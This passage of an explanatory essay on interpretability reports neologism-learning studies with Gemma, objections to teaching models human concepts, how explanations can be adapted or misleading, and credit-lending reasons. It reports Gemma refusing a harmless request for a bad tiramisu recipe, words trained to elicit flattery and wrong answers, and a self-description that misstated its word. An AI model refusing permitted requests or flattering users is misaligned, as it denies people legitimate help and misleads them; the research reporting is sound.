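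That word conveyed a human idea to a model. Interpretability needs communication from models to people, for which the paper offers less evidence. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. People could learn something about Gemma's scoring from such results, but nobody tested whether using the word helped people predict the scores.

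A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, examined whether a model could explain its new words. The researchers trained words for seven behaviours, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and asked Gemma what each word meant. They then put Gemma's description into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how far each prompt moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the training examples, with 100 per cent meaning a full match.

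| What the prompt contained | Average over seven behaviours |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| Gemma's long description of it | 83% |
| Gemma's best one-word synonym | 39% |

Gemma offered one strange synonym, "lack", for the word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call this a *machine-only synonym* because it has a consistent effect on models, but few people would guess that it means "brief".

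A description can also make sense to people and still give them the wrong idea. Gemma's description of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with truncated sentences or random characters, but the researchers had trained the word on deliberately incorrect answers, which is a different fault. Gemma's long description of the word still scored 127 per cent, meaning that it produced answers that were even more wrong than the training examples. The test measured only how wrong the answers were, not whether they were wrong in the way the word was meant to convey.

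Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also answer several objections to their proposal, including that models will come to share people's concepts as they grow. They reply that models will probably remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that models which surpass people will have concepts people lack. The fall in agreement with ClickMe maps among the most accurate networks supports their reply, while the human-like errors of recent models on Gestalt grouping support the objection.

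Another objection is that existing language can already describe any concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that it may, but think the descriptions would often be too long to use, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. In their follow-up, long descriptions in ordinary English worked almost as well as the new words, which gives the objection some support. But the researchers had chosen behaviours that people could already name, and a concept peculiar to a model would be a harder test.

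Others would prefer an exact account of a network's mechanism, with every feature and connection mapped. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt this is feasible for large models, and point out that a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system has not been enough for biologists to understand the worm. They concede that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness either. They count a word as successful if people can communicate something useful with it, and someone can use a word to get a certain kind of answer without knowing how the model produces it.

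### Adapting explanations to the reader

*Processing, Priming, Probing* (2025) distinguishes three ways people can shape an explanation. They can change the finished explanation, build their knowledge into an existing method before it runs, or supervise the design of a new method. The paper warns that explanations designed around people often represent the model less accurately, and it proposes requiring explanations both to suit people and to represent the model accurately.

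Each kind of change could help or harm someone trying to understand the grass classifier. A designer who smooths a speckled heat map makes it easier to read, but one who removes the meadow because users find it confusing hides the main evidence. A method limited to concepts that farmers know would work well if those concepts included "grass", but if they included only parts of animals, the method would have to attribute the decision to an animal part. If developers refined a method until users rated its explanations highly, it might learn to highlight the cow instead of the grass.

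An explanation can also be useful for a task while misdescribing how the model works. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), Li argues that explanations should be accurate and also help people act. In his system, language models write explanations, make predictions from them, and revise them to improve the predictions. But Li defines faithfulness as agreement with the true relationships in the data, while Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean agreement with what the model computed. By Li's definition, "cows have hooves and horns" could be a faithful explanation of why a picture shows a cow, even if the classifier it accompanied relied on grass. This is less of a problem in Li's own system, which bases its predictions on its explanations. If a separate model made the predictions, such an explanation could teach people about cows while hiding the model's mistakes.

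Developers could check for this by giving one group of people the original explanation and another the adapted one, then asking both to predict the model's answers, including for unusual inputs such as an empty meadow. If the group given the adapted explanation liked it more but made worse predictions, the adaptation would have removed something important.

### Should models reason like people at all?

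Human reasoning is not always worth copying. Lampinen and colleagues found that people tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable, and a model trained to match people closely would share that fault. A chess program trained to reason like a grandmaster might never have considered withdrawing the queen. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain positions and so overlook other ideas, whereas AlphaZero applies its concepts more flexibly.

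A model that makes different mistakes from a person can also correct some of the person's mistakes. In the earlier example, a person misclassified ten photographs out of 100 and a model misclassified 20. If they share seven of these errors, the model correctly classifies only three of the ten photographs that the person gets wrong, compared with eight on average if their errors are independent.

To benefit from this, someone has to work out whether to believe the person or the model when they disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 26 photographs, and the person is right about 18 of them. Always following the model would therefore make the results worse. Explanations could help, but only if people can check them against something they know.

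Li notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. Applicants cannot be expected to study hundreds of decisions to understand those reasons, as a researcher might, and a lender that replaced its model might have to teach everyone a new set of concepts.

Even familiar concepts do not settle which reason is right. Li simulated credit scores from a simple formula and trained five models that all predicted them with little error. In the formula, the share of available credit a person was using mattered slightly more than late payments, but an attribution method ranked late payments higher in two of the models. Two equally accurate models could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons for a refusal.

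The law requires reasons that are true of the model and clear enough for someone to dispute, but it does not require the model to reason as a loan officer would. A model that used a simple but unusual rule could meet both requirements, just as a mathematician can check a proof that she would never have found.

The case for human-like reasoning is stronger when a model's results are hard to check without understanding its reasoning. People who don't understand why AlphaZero withdrew its queen can play on and see whether the plan works. But a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan, so a bad reason for refusing may go unnoticed unless someone can judge the reason itself.
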